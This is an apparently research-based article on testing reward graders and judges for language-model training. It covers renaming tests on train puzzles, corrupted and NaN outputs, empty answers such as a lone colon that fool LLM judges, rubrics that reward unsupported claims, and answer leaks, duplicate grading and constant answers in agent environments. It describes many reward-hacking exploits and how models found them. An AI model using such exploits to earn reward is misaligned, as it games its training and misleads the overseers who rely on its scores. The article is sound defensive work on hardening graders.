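To find out whether the grader could cause the shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the train puzzles. The runs differed only in the grader that supplied the reward. One grader used the original names, and the other used the renamed puzzles. Each run lasted about 500 steps, and the researchers tracked both graders' scores throughout. The maximum reward was 10.

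In the run with the weaker grader, that grader's score and the score on the renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The weaker grader's score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. If the reward was all or nothing, about 35 percent of the answers were shortcuts by the end. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

This is much better evidence than the comparison between finished models, because the starting model and the training set-up were the same. But it comes from a single pair of runs on one small model. Short trial runs can also miss this kind of flaw, since a trial of 200 steps would have shown nothing wrong.

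A gap near zero doesn't prove that the second model learned to find real rules, because an answer that wrongly passes both graders doesn't widen the gap. For example, if no two trains in a puzzle have the same set of cars, an answer could describe each eastbound train in full ("a short red car and a long blue one, or a long green one and ...") without naming any of them. This answer would pass both graders, even though it only lists the trains at greater length. The instructions specify a minimal rule, but neither grader checks the length.

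A tester could catch this by generating new trains, labelling them with the hidden rule and checking the answer's predictions against those labels. But that would also reject some honest answers, because a few trains may not be enough to determine the rule. "Eastbound if it has no blue car" is a reasonable answer to the two-train puzzle, but it would misclassify a train with a single green car as eastbound.

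### Putting the relation in the reward

In the second training run, the relation was part of the reward. This needn't add any work, because a genuine rule passes both versions and the grader only has to run the renamed one. The group now includes both graders in its dataset. According to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the renamed version is called `validation_program` and the weaker one `validation_program_shortcuts`, which should help keep people from training on the weaker one by accident.

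Other projects put relations in the reward to make models more consistent. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) shuffles the options in multiple-choice questions and gives part of the reward for choosing the same content in every order. If "Paris" moves from option A to option C, the model should change its letter from A to C. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) covers changes that should matter as well as changes that shouldn't. It trains a model on reasoning about norms, uses a logic solver to work out whether a change to the case alters the answer, and rewards the model for getting that right.

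Rewarding consistency alone would introduce a new flaw, because a model that always picks the same wrong option is perfectly consistent. The multiple-choice project therefore also rewards correct answers. *CTE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict how a software service will behave after a code edit, faces a related problem. A model that ignores every edit can still score well on edits that have no effect. In one setting, 34.3 percent of a DeepSeek model's wrong predictions about edits that did have an effect matched what the unedited program would have returned. The benchmark therefore requires users to report the scores for both kinds of edit together.

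Once a relation is part of the reward, it is no longer an independent test, because training favours any answer that satisfies it, including the full train descriptions mentioned above. A team that adds a relation to the reward should keep some other checks out of the reward.

### Could the test have come before training?

Helff and colleagues ran their test on answers from models and didn't present it as an audit before training. But given the grader's definition, a tester could have found this flaw without any model. A short program can read the labels in each puzzle, list the eastbound trains and submit that list. The weaker grader must accept every such list, because each list implies exactly the labels that the grader checks.

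The toolkit's tests already do this on a small scale. For a puzzle with four trains, lukashelff wrote a correct rule, a list and a wrong rule by hand. The tests check that the graders treat each one as expected. The tests also run the benchmark's reference solutions through both graders and flag any that fail, which is a good way to check that the renaming works.

Renaming the objects exposes the flaw only when the tester supplies a bad answer that depends on the names. A reference solution passes the weaker grader under both sets of names, so a tester who tried only reference solutions would find no violations and might conclude that the grader was sound.

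Copying the expected results into the required format is an easy way to make such an answer. The equivalent in coding is a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored outputs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists code that branches on sample inputs, expected strings or the names of test files among the ways coding agents exploit their graders. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, probes suspected cases by changing the special input slightly. If a temperature converter handles 37 °C correctly only because the tests use that value, trying 38 °C will expose it. The tester needs to know the right output for 38 °C, whereas renaming the trains doesn't require working out anything new.

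An existing model can also supply the bad answers. GPT-5 Nano answered all 1,000 puzzles for $2.81, while the training experiment took about 48 hours on 64 high-end GPUs. GPT-4o's answers, however, cost $20.03 and wouldn't have exposed the flaw.

### When renaming fails

The renaming must give each object its own new name and use that name everywhere. If a faulty program renamed both car0 and car1 to c1, c1 would be both red and blue and belong to both trains. The correct rule would then classify both trains as eastbound and fail, causing a false alarm. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) makes the same distinction for computer code. Replacing each name consistently preserves the program's logic, while choosing a new random name at each occurrence destroys the links between where the program sets a value and where it uses it.

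The names must also carry no meaning that the task depends on. In the train puzzles, train0 is just a label, but in software, a function name like "withdraw" helps people and models understand what the function does. When *CTE-Bench* replaced such names before models saw the code, scores on edits that mattered fell by 2.7 points. Helff and colleagues rename only after the model answers, so they avoid this problem and the model can't learn to see through the new names. But renaming after the answer can still cause false alarms in software. If other programs call the function as "withdraw", a correct solution has to use that name, and it will fail once the tester changes it.

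All of the published results come from train puzzles, which suit the test unusually well because a correct answer never has to mention a particular train. Many tasks lack this property. If the question were "which train is the longest?", the correct answer would be a name, and the tester would have to rename the train in the answer as well as in the puzzle. But a list of trains renamed in the same way would also pass, so the test could no longer distinguish a memorised answer from one the model had worked out.

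## Can altered answers expose a faulty grader?

Renaming the objects in a task works only when the names don't matter, but a tester can alter the answer in almost any task. A grader should stop rewarding a correct answer if the tester makes it wrong, but should still reward it after a harmless rewrite. Testers need to check both because a grader can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of 500 maths problems, a program had a false-reject rate of 10.4 percent and no false accepts, while a language model had a false-reject rate of 16.2 percent and a false-accept rate of 33.6 percent. Unit tests are an exception among programs because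 they often accept wrong code.

### Spoiling the reference outputs

Terminal-Bench-Science is a benchmark in which agents do scientific computing and submit results such as fitted parameters, reconstructed maps and proofs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested its graders with a degradation relation. A script made the reference outputs wrong by scaling the numbers, adding noise, replacing values with infinity or "not a number" (NaN), shuffling rows, filling in constants or cutting the output short. Each altered output then went through the task's real grader, which should have rejected it.

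Rajan ran 780 mutants across 40 tasks. In 35 tasks, the grader accepted no clearly wrong output whose error exceeded the task's stated precision. Four graders accepted outputs that were scaled or corrupted beyond that precision. Another gave full reward when every optimum's location was NaN, because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table.

NaN is worth trying even on a grader that reads every value. In most programming languages, checking whether NaN is greater or less than a number always returns "false". A grader that rejects an answer if its error exceeds 0.01 will therefore accept NaN, while one that accepts an answer only if its error is at most 0.01 will reject it. The two rules agree on every ordinary number.

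Language models failed to trick any of the five loose graders. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack each grader once without seeing the tests and once after reading them. A separate agent had an hour per task to work out how the grader behaved and try at least three kinds of attack, but it finished only four of the five tasks. The failures are not surprising, since a model looking for a shortcut is unlikely to work out the right map and then multiply it by 1.3.

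For the same reason, some of these flaws may never become exploits. They can still weaken training, because a model whose method overestimates everything by a third would get full reward, leaving no additional reward for improving. The NaN flaw is more serious because a model could find the smallest value without recording where it occurs and still get full reward.

Rajan repaired four of the five graders so that the reference still passes and every listed mutant fails. The fifth accepts a susceptibility map with all its values multiplied by 1.34. Legitimate methods for reconstructing such a map can underestimate the true values, so someone who knows the field has to decide how much error to allow.

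Crudely altered answers can make a grader look better than it is. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that its grader handled conspicuous changes well, so the developers built a harder test with five families of alterations. Some of the changes were harmless and some made the output wrong. The developers then froze the program that made the alterations and ran it on tasks they had not used while designing it. The grader gave the wrong verdict on 9 of 1,200 cases, according to labels the developers had assigned in advance.

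A single type of damage can also pass on some answers and fail on others. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, changed correct maths answers by 1 and submitted them to four graders. Three rejected every altered answer. The fourth rejected them all when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more. This grader allowed a relative error of up to 0.0001, and

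|10,001 − 10,000| / 10,000 = 0.0001,

which is just within the limit. For a correct answer of 9,999 the relative error is 1/9,999, which is just over it. Overall, the grader accepted 16 percent of the altered answers, but that average hides a fault that is completely predictable. A tester who tried only small numbers would have missed it.

### Planted bugs and a stricter grader

Ray's study tests graders for maths answers, tool calls and short Python functions. A tool call is structured text, here in JSON, that names a tool and gives its arguments. For each kind of task, Ray wrote a deliberately faulty grader and a strict one. The table lists the faults.

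| Task | Fault | Faulty grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Loose extraction | Takes the first number anywhere in the text | Takes the marked final answer |
| Maths | Missing marker | Accepts an unmarked answer | Requires a marker |
| Maths | Contradictions | Ignores conflicting final answers | Rejects them |
| Maths | Loose tolerance | Accepts a nearby wrong number | Allows only a tiny error |
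| Tool call | Format check only | Checks that the required fields exist | Checks the tool's name and the values |
| Tool call | Extra fields | Ignores them | Rejects them |
| Tool call | Duplicate fields | Keeps one and ignores the other | Rejects them |
| Tool call | Embedded call | Finds a call inside other text | Requires the call alone |
| Code | Visible tests only | Runs the tests the model can see | Runs hidden tests too |
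| Code | Printed answers | Accepts the expected text if the program prints it | Requires the right return value |
| Code | No time limit | Can hang on an endless loop | Stops the program |

Ray then generated altered answers and ran the faulty and strict graders on them. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the faulty graders accepted an average of 83.2 percent of wrong maths answers, 86.9 percent of wrong tool calls and 55.7 percent of wrong programs, while the strict graders accepted none.

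Ray planted the bugs, so these rates don't measure how common such bugs are in practice. The rates also depend on the mix of alterations. Ray describes eight kinds of damage to tool calls, and most repairs to that grader removed about an eighth of the 500 cases. The rate of 86.9 percent therefore mostly reflects how many kinds of damage the grader failed to detect.

The repairs are more informative. Ray fixed each faulty grader one step at a time and counted the wrong answers that it still accepted.

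| Task | Wrong answers accepted after each repair |
|---|---|
| Maths, 120 wrong answers | 100 at first, 28 after requiring a marked final answer, 28 after rejecting contradictions, 0 after tightening the tolerance |
| Tool calls, 500 wrong answers | 437 at first, 374 after checking the tool's name, 187 after checking the values, 124 after rejecting extra fields, 62 after rejecting duplicates, 0 after requiring the call alone |
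| Code, 100 wrong answers | 55 at first, 26 after ignoring printed text, 0 after adding hidden tests |

Rejecting contradictions did not lower the maths count, but the check may still be useful. Each repair is credited only with what the earlier ones missed, so this check could have lowered the count substantially if the repairs had been applied in a different order.

Ray also tried existing checkers. Of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong, math-verify accepted only the ten mentioned earlier, which lacked the required final-answer format. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60. Both accepted all 40 correct answers. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A grader that crashes on every input would get the same perfect score, so a tester should count crashes separately from rejections.

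Comparing a faulty grader with a strict one is differential testing, which runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs. Metamorphic testing instead runs one program on two related inputs. If two graders disagree, at least one is wrong, but if both contain the same mistake, they will agree. Differential testing also needs a second grader, and a team that already has a better one would normally just use it. The method makes more sense when the better grader is too slow or expensive to run on every answer.

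Many of Ray's altered answers could serve in a metamorphic test without the strict grader. The tester would submit a correct tool call, change one argument to a wrong value, and require the grader to accept the first call and reject the second. Including the correct call would catch a grader that rejects everything. Such a grader would have scored perfectly on Ray's tool-call and code sets, which contained only wrong answers.

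### Rewording answers for a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that scores answers, usually after learning from people's judgments of which answers are better. Nobody can find a loose tolerance by reading its code, so altered answers are especially useful for testing it.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten leading reward models on pairs of answers, one known to be better than the other. They applied 28 alterations, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text, adding typos, paraphrasing, and renaming variables in code. A good reward model should prefer the same answer before and after. Let x be the question, y₁ the better answer and y₂ the worse one, with a prime for the altered versions. The relation is

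RM(x, y₁) > RM(x, y₂) if and only if RM(x′, y₁′) > RM(x′, y₂′).

Wu and colleagues compare rankings because a change may slightly affect an answer's quality. For example, stray quotation marks make an answer a little worse, but if both answers have them, the better one should still rank higher.

The models often failed. In the maths pairs, every correct answer had its result in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from more than 95 percent to 73 percent, so part of its original accuracy came from favouring boxed answers. Some alterations pushed accuracy below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate one on the original pairs lost its lead after 18 of the 28 alterations.

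Altering both answers in the same way can hide a flaw in the grader. Suppose quotation marks add 4 points to any answer. A good answer then rises from 7 to 11 and a bad one from 4 to 8, so the good answer still scores higher and the relation holds. But in training, a bad answer with quotation marks would score 8, while a good one without them would score 7. To catch this, the tester has to alter only the bad answer and check that it still scores lower. Wu and colleagues found that some alterations changed the scores drastically but left the ranking almost intact.

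They also trained a sturdier reward model. Ordinary training minimises the gap between the model's score and a target score s that people provided. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for scoring a paraphrase ỹ differently from the original y:

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α (RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²,

with α = 10. The second term is an invariance relation used as a training signal. The table shows how often each model preferred the better answer.

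| Type of question | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Sturdier, original | Sturdier, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Maths and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Although the training used only paraphrases, it also helped with most of the other alterations. The new model did better on altered answers in every category except safety, but worse on the original answers in all four categories. When Wu and colleagues used each model to pick the best of 64 answers, another language model rated the new model's choices better in up to 59 percent of comparisons. Later projects, including *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), have used the same benchmark to compare other training methods.

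Rewording can also show what a trained model has learned to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained a language model to score well on a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and then rephrased the language model's solutions. The rephrasing removed 43 percent of the gain in reward, so much of that gain came from the model's wording rather than its reasoning.

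### Different relations for different judges

Whether an alteration should change an answer's score can depend on what the judge is grading. Changing the layout shouldn't affect a score for factual accuracy but might reasonably affect one for professionalism. Adding a relevant detail should lower a score for brevity and may raise one for completeness.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests any judge by altering answers in a fixed set of ways. Some alterations make an answer clearly break the grading criteria, which should flip the verdict. Others change the layout, wording or length while keeping the quality the same, which shouldn't change the score.

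Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, instead have a language-model agent write relations for each judge after reading its instructions, its code and some sample texts. For a judge of toxicity, the agent took a neutral summary of a council programme and added a sneering remark, with no swear words, that compared a residents' group to a daycare room. The toxicity score must then satisfy

s_altered ≥ s_original − ε,

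where ε is a small allowance for random variation. This relation is weak, because a judge that ignores the insult entirely will pass. Requiring the score to rise by some minimum amount would be a better test.

Ludwick and Hsiao ran both methods on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Their agent proposed 133 relations, of which 108 passed a panel of language-model checks for suitability to the judge in question. Of those, 77 produced mostly valid test cases, and 31 of the 77 revealed at least one violation. Violations appeared in every judge. The fixed set had only seven suitable alterations, which gave 21 valid combinations of alteration and judge. Ten of these combinations revealed a violation, none of them in the professionalism or toxicity judges.

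The 31 violated relations may overstate the number of real faults. Each judge scored each text only once, and a relation counted as violated if even one of its cases, of which there were up to ten, failed. If 5 percent of sound pairs failed by chance, about 40 percent of ten-case relations would contain a violation, which is the share Ludwick and Hsiao found. The allowance ε should have prevented many accidental failures, but only repeated runs could show how many remained.

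Their other result is more convincing. They ranked 11 models by how often each satisfied the faithfulness relations, and compared this with a ranking based on human labels. The correlation was 0.85 using the agent's relations and 0.10 using the fixed set, though the agent's relations had the advantage of more test cases (165 versus 55).

### Answers with nothing in them

The most extreme way to spoil a correct answer is to replace it with an empty one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many judges accept empty answers. They noticed the problem when a model in training began to write only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and its judge kept rewarding them.

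They tested a range of judges with ten such answers, including a blank space, a full stop, a colon and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The questions came from five collections covering maths and general knowledge, and each judge was given the reference answer. The table shows how often several of the judges accepted an empty answer.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
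| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

All of these models are at least a year old, and newer judges may do better. The test is still useful because ordinary accuracy checks missed the flaw. Qwen2.5 72B agreed closely with human graders on 500 normal answers, with a kappa of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. A model in training may well try answering with a lone colon, which people almost never see when grading normal answers.

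This test doesn't strictly need a metamorphic relation, because the right verdict on an empty answer is already known. The repair is closer to one. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. A typical fragment contains only a statement that the solver needs to find the average of some donations. They labelled all the fragments as wrong, added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers, and trained small models on the combined set. The 7-billion-parameter model is listed in the table as Master-RM 7B. None of the ten test phrases appeared among the fragments, so the model had not just memorised them. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, so it had not become too strict on normal answers.

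Other repairs were less reliable. Asking Qwen2.5 72B to reason before judging and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered its false-accept rate on one collection of general questions from 51.4 to 5.3 percent, but raised it on grade-school maths from 87.6 to 95.5 percent. Showing the model only the answer and the reference, without the question, lowered the maths rate from 87.6 percent to zero, but lowered the rate on open-ended reasoning questions only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent. Some answers also make no sense without the question.

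A judge that rejects all ten phrases may still accept others. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searches for new ones automatically, using the judge's predictions of which words are likely to come next. This favours ordinary-looking phrases, which a model in training could plausibly write. Gupta and Joshi report that the phrases it found had false-accept rates above 90 percent for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. They treat that as an upper bound, since more realistic phrases added to an answer reached 27.5 to 58 percent on judges based on Llama and at most 23 percent on others. Further training on the discovered phrases made the judges much harder to fool, but a new search still found phrases with false-accept rates of 8.75 to 31 percent.

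### Rubrics that reward an unsupported claim

A judge can also apply its instructions perfectly and still reward the wrong answer. Many teams now have a language model write a rubric (a list of criteria, each worth points) for each question and have another model score answers against it. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested such rubrics on 169 questions that nobody can honestly answer from the evidence provided.

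One question asks for the probability, as a single percentage, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and is very weak for hospital patients, so an honest answer has to explain that the evidence gives no such number. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that awarded full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", reasoning that no trials meant no chance of the drug working. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

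To test a rubric, Qin and colleagues gave it to an attacking model, Claude Opus 5, which wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible. A weaker model then scored both the attack and a prepared honest answer. Opus 5 also compared the attack with a document listing what an honest answer may and may not claim. The rubric failed if the attack broke those rules and scored at least as high as the honest answer. This test is a degradation relation in which the attacker reads the rubric before choosing how to make the answer worse.

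Eleven models each wrote rubrics for 150 of the questions, and the share that failed ranged from 8 percent for Opus 5 to 26 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 questions chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, failure rates ranged from 36 to 98 percent. Rubrics based on the document of permitted claims never failed on those 45 questions, so it was possible to write rubrics that passed.

Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the failure rate on the 45 hard questions from 36 to 22 percent for Opus 5, from 42 to 36 percent for a GPT-5.6 model and from 67 to 49 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. With so few questions, the first two changes could be due to chance. Qin and colleagues didn't check whether the new instruction led to rubrics that reward refusal too readily, but a team could check this on the benchmark's 48 answerable questions.

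The exact failure rates are uncertain because they depend on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only the judge for 45 finished attacks, the failure rate was 33 percent with Opus 5, 76 percent with GPT-5.6 and 67 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two models also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus 5 flagged as dishonest, so the judges differed in strictness.

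Rubrics from the same model also vary. Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 hard questions, and for 27 of those questions, at least one rubric failed and at least one did not. Testing a few of a model's rubrics is therefore a poor way to predict whether its next one will fail, and a team that generates a rubric for every question should test each of them.

### Right answers that fail

Harmless rewrites of a correct answer test for the opposite fault, rejecting answers that are right. Xin applied 43 kinds of alteration to 4,990 correct maths answers and ran four graders on the results, producing 307,420 verdicts. Many of the alterations preserve the mathematical meaning by construction, so rejecting one of those is a false reject. The table covers only the formats that each grader is supposed to handle.

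| Grader | Correct rewrites accepted | Cases with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade of text, number and algebra checks | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, default settings | 79.9% | 100% |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% |

The cascade, the grader that accepted wrong answers from 10,000 upwards, never rejected a correct rewrite. It crashed or timed out on the ones it didn't accept. Ordinary training code would probably give no reward for a rejection, a crash or a timeout, but the repairs differ, since one grader needs to read more formats and another needs to compare answers better.

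Most of the rejections were caused by trivial differences. Both versions of math-verify accepted 1/2 in LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting mathematics, but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures under the default settings. About half of the rewrites tested for that version made such changes, so its acceptance rate depends partly on which alterations Xin chose, and models don't produce them all equally often. Ray's replay found no false rejects in math-verify, but it included only 40 correct answers, and the alterations Ray lists don't include stray punctuation.

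The problem occurs in real training data as well as in artificial rewrites. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of about 226,000 answers that rule-based graders had rejected, which found that 38.5 percent were correct. The graders had usually rejected these because of differences in language, format or notation. Gupta and Joshi also report that such graders accept 86 to 93 percent of correct maths answers but only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers to general science questions.

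Repairing a false accept can easily create false rejects. The grader that accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000 would need a relative tolerance below 0.000001 to reject 1,000,001 in place of 1,000,000 as well. But it would then reject 3.1416 for π, a good approximation with a relative error of about 0.0000023. A better repair is to require an exact match when the correct answer is a whole number and keep the old tolerance for decimals.

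Extra tests can also cause a grader to reject correct solutions. In Rajan's separate audit of coding tasks, 61.9 percent of the tests that a language model wrote to block bad solutions also failed the reference solution. After each repair, a tester should therefore rerun the grader on the reference solutions and their harmless rewrites as well as the spoiled answers.

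## Which flaws in real agent environments could relations catch?

Testing a grader with altered answers can show what is wrong with it, but not which faults are common across a large training run. *Avalon-M1* lists the faults found in one such run. The company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in groups of up to nine agents on tasks such as software engineering, finance and scientific research. The run used 147 environments, some built by the company and some public. Nearly all the public ones had problems at first.

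### How the audit worked

During training, the team audited the environments by studying what the agents did. Every one to three days it collected between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts and made a record of each, with every tool result, every error and the reason the attempt ended. It then looked for four things:

- broken rules, such as an attempt with two final results or a reward that was not a finite number
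- attempts that ended because something crashed
- suspicious activity, such as an agent reading the grader's files, or feedback that looked like a reference solution
- odd scores, since a large group of attempts with exactly the same score usually meant that a constant answer was earning it

The team also rebuilt the work that agents had submitted in the three best attempts in each environment and checked what it actually did. Before acting on any finding, the team confirmed the problem in the raw logs.

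Its first lesson was that "the policy is the most thorough auditor". Many types of flaw showed up in the agents' behaviour before anyone noticed them in the code. Attack-based audits such as Rajan's try to find some of these flaws before training by having an existing model attack the grader.

A list made this way leans towards flaws that agents exploited or that stopped attempts from finishing. The four checks might not have revealed a grader that rejected an unusual but correct answer.

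### What a tester could have checked first

*Avalon-M1* groups the flaws by how they work and, for each type, counts the repositories where the team merged at least one fix. The last two columns of the table, which are not from the audit, give a check that a tester could have run before training and a prediction of how well it would have worked, based only on the audit's descriptions. One repository can appear in several rows, so the counts don't sum to the number of repositories.

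| Flaw | Repositories | Possible check | Likely to catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, attached data or errors leak the answer | 60 | Swap the hidden answer | Usually |
| Crashes and stalls end attempts | 49 | Repeat a script on a busy system | Sometimes |
| The environment grades repeat submissions again | 48 | Submit the same answer twice | Yes |
| Wrong grades and broken tasks | 34 | Submit the reference solution, then damage it | Often |
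| Agents interfere with each other | 24 | Run a script alone, then alongside others | Sometimes |
| An ungraded message ends the attempt | 24 | Add a harmless message before the answer | Yes |
| Checks block honest work or hide results | 23 | Submit harmless rewrites of good work | Often |
| Constant answers score well | 16 | Submit constant answers | Yes |
| A from-scratch program relies on an existing one | 15 | Remove the existing program and rerun | Sometimes |
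| The agent can find the solution | 14 | None that only changes inputs | Rarely |
| The reward pays for activity, or pays for losing | 11 | Add pointless actions, or compare a win with a loss | Yes |
| A language-model grader gives no usable verdict | 11 | Make the answer longer | Sometimes |
| Unstable or badly ordered task lists | 3 | Load the list twice | Sometimes |
| Tables of stored answers | 2 | Rewrite the test inputs | Depends on the rewrite |

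The prediction for wrong grades can't be stronger than "often", because whether the tester notices depends on where the error is. If a grader mixes up metres and feet, the reference solution will probably fail, and the tester will notice. But if the reference solution itself is wrong, it will pass, and damaging it will lower the score as expected, so the tester won't see a problem.

Crashes become reward flaws when the environment scores them as zero. Suppose a thorough approach scores 1 whenever it finishes, but half of its attempts run out of memory and get 0. Training will favour a hasty approach that always scores 0.6, because the thorough one averages only 0.5. To catch this, a relation can require that a fixed script earn the same reward on a busy system as on an idle one, or get no grade. But the tester has to guess what kind of load the real run will produce.

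### Swapping the hidden answer

The most common flaw in the environments was leaking the answer. Some leaked it in their feedback, others in data attached to a tool's result or in an error message meant to help the agent try again. SWE-rebench V2, a public set of coding tasks, returned the name and result of each hidden test after every failed submission.

A tester can look for such leaks by running the same script twice with different hidden answers. Let a be a fixed list of actions, let k and k′ be two reference solutions, and let V(a, k) be everything the agent would see. If a is equally wrong under both reference solutions, then

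V(a, k) = V(a, k′).

For example, suppose the script submits 7 when the stored answer is 12, then submits 7 again after the tester changes the stored answer to 15. The relation holds if the reply is "incorrect" both times, but not if the replies are "incorrect, expected 12" and "incorrect, expected 15". In a coding task, the tester could replace one hidden test with another that the submission also fails, and check that the feedback doesn't change.

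The idea comes from computer security, where non-interference means that changing a secret input must not change what an outsider can see. Checking this takes a pair of runs, because one run can't show whether a number in the output came from the secret. *Hyperfuzzing* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2023) presents a tool that generates such pairs automatically. It was tested on ten programs with known leaks, the largest with more than 900,000 lines. In twenty 24-hour trials per program, it found the leak in all ten, though not in every trial. Existing tools found at most four. One of the leaks was Heartbleed, a bug that exposed secret data in the memory of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It had gone unnoticed for more than two years, although OpenSSL had automated tests.

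Tools can leak hidden information, just as text can. In the game Minecraft, many language-model agents dig for ore by calling a ready-made tool that reads the game's internal map and takes the agent straight to the nearest ore, even if solid rock hides it. In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an interface whose tools use only what the agent has seen or touched. They tested it by running a fixed script in pairs of worlds that differed in one hidden fact, such as which of two walls had ore behind it. The script had to produce the same behaviour in both worlds.

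They also ran the script with the ordinary map-reading tools, and it dug up the sealed ore, which confirmed that the test could detect a leak. Someone testing a training environment can do the same by deliberately putting the answer in an error message and checking that the swap exposes the leak.

Three mid-sized models found a diamond in 76 to 94 percent of attempts when the interface could read the hidden map, and in 32 to 40 percent when it couldn't. For two of the models, letting only the tools read the map closed 70 to 98 percent of the gap in scores, so checking the text the model sees would have missed most of the leak's effect. An agent trained with the ordinary tools could earn high rewards without learning to search.

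The swap has some practical difficulties. Times and session numbers change from run to run, so a tester should first run the script twice with the same hidden answer to see what varies anyway. The score can also reveal the answer. If a grader reports 1 − |a − k|/100 for a guess a, where k is the hidden answer, between 0 and 100, an agent that guesses 0 and gets 0.38 can work out that k is 62. The swap will show that the score depends on k, but every useful score does, so the tester has to decide whether the agent should see the score before the attempt ends.

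A more serious limitation is that the swap finds only leaks that come from the stored answer. If someone accidentally typed the answer into a task's instructions, changing the stored answer leaves the instructions as they were, and the relation holds. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) describes an experiment in which leaks in both the error messages and the task descriptions nearly reversed the main conclusion. The fix was a program that searches everything the model can read for a list of known answers, including phrases such as "11 eggs" as well as exact values. A search like this finds typed-in answers, but only in the listed wordings. The swap can catch unlisted wordings if they come from the stored answer, so the two methods complement each other quite well.

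Repeating the swap after each repair is also worthwhile. In *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, Zhu and Chang (2026) studied a system that tries to identify which components of a decision-making program contain a planted fault. In nine development cases, some of the system's checks revealed the faulty pair. After the researchers removed those checks, the system still found the pair in eight of the nine cases, because tests of single components also revealed it. Zhu and Chang recommend swapping the hidden target as a routine test.

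In forecasting and trading tasks, the agent must not see future data. A tester can replace all the data after the agent's first decision with invented numbers, rerun the script, and require everything the agent sees before that decision to stay the same. But a model may remember what happened. In a cricket-betting environment, *Avalon-M1* agents won 61.8 percent of their bets, compared with the 57.5 percent that a well-calibrated market implied. Replacing the data wouldn't detect this, because the leak is in the model's memory and not in the environment. For a catastrophe-insurance simulator, the team instead randomly altered the historical storms so that agents couldn't recognise the season.

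### Submitting twice

A second, identical submission should add nothing to the reward. If it does, the error can become large in *Avalon-M1*, which adds up the rewards from every tool call by every agent in the group. For example, if an answer is worth 0.6 and the environment grades it afresh each time, the rewards for nine agents who each submit it once will add up to 5.4. The tester should therefore also submit the second copy as a different agent.

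The count of 48 may overstate how often agents exploited this, because it includes every environment that adopted a software release blocking second grades, whether or not any agent had submitted twice. Some environments for building software from scratch reward only improvement over the previous version, so an identical copy gets no reward there anyway.

Equally simple tests would have caught two of the reward-design faults. In one, the reward grew with the number of tool calls, so adding a pointless call to a recorded attempt would have raised its score. For the other, comparing the scores of one win and one loss would have revealed that losing a game earned as much reward as winning it.

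### Answers that ignore the question

If most test cases have the same right answer, an agent can do well by always giving that answer. In one environment, agents write a graphics driver, and many of the tests give it a small graphics program called a shader to compile. The driver should reject 93 percent of the visible shaders. The three best attempts scored 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80 percent of each score, or about 0.57 to 0.61, came from rejecting every shader. The best honest attempt scored only 0.37. In another environment, printing "error" for every test earned three quarters of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts got exactly the score that printing "error" gives.

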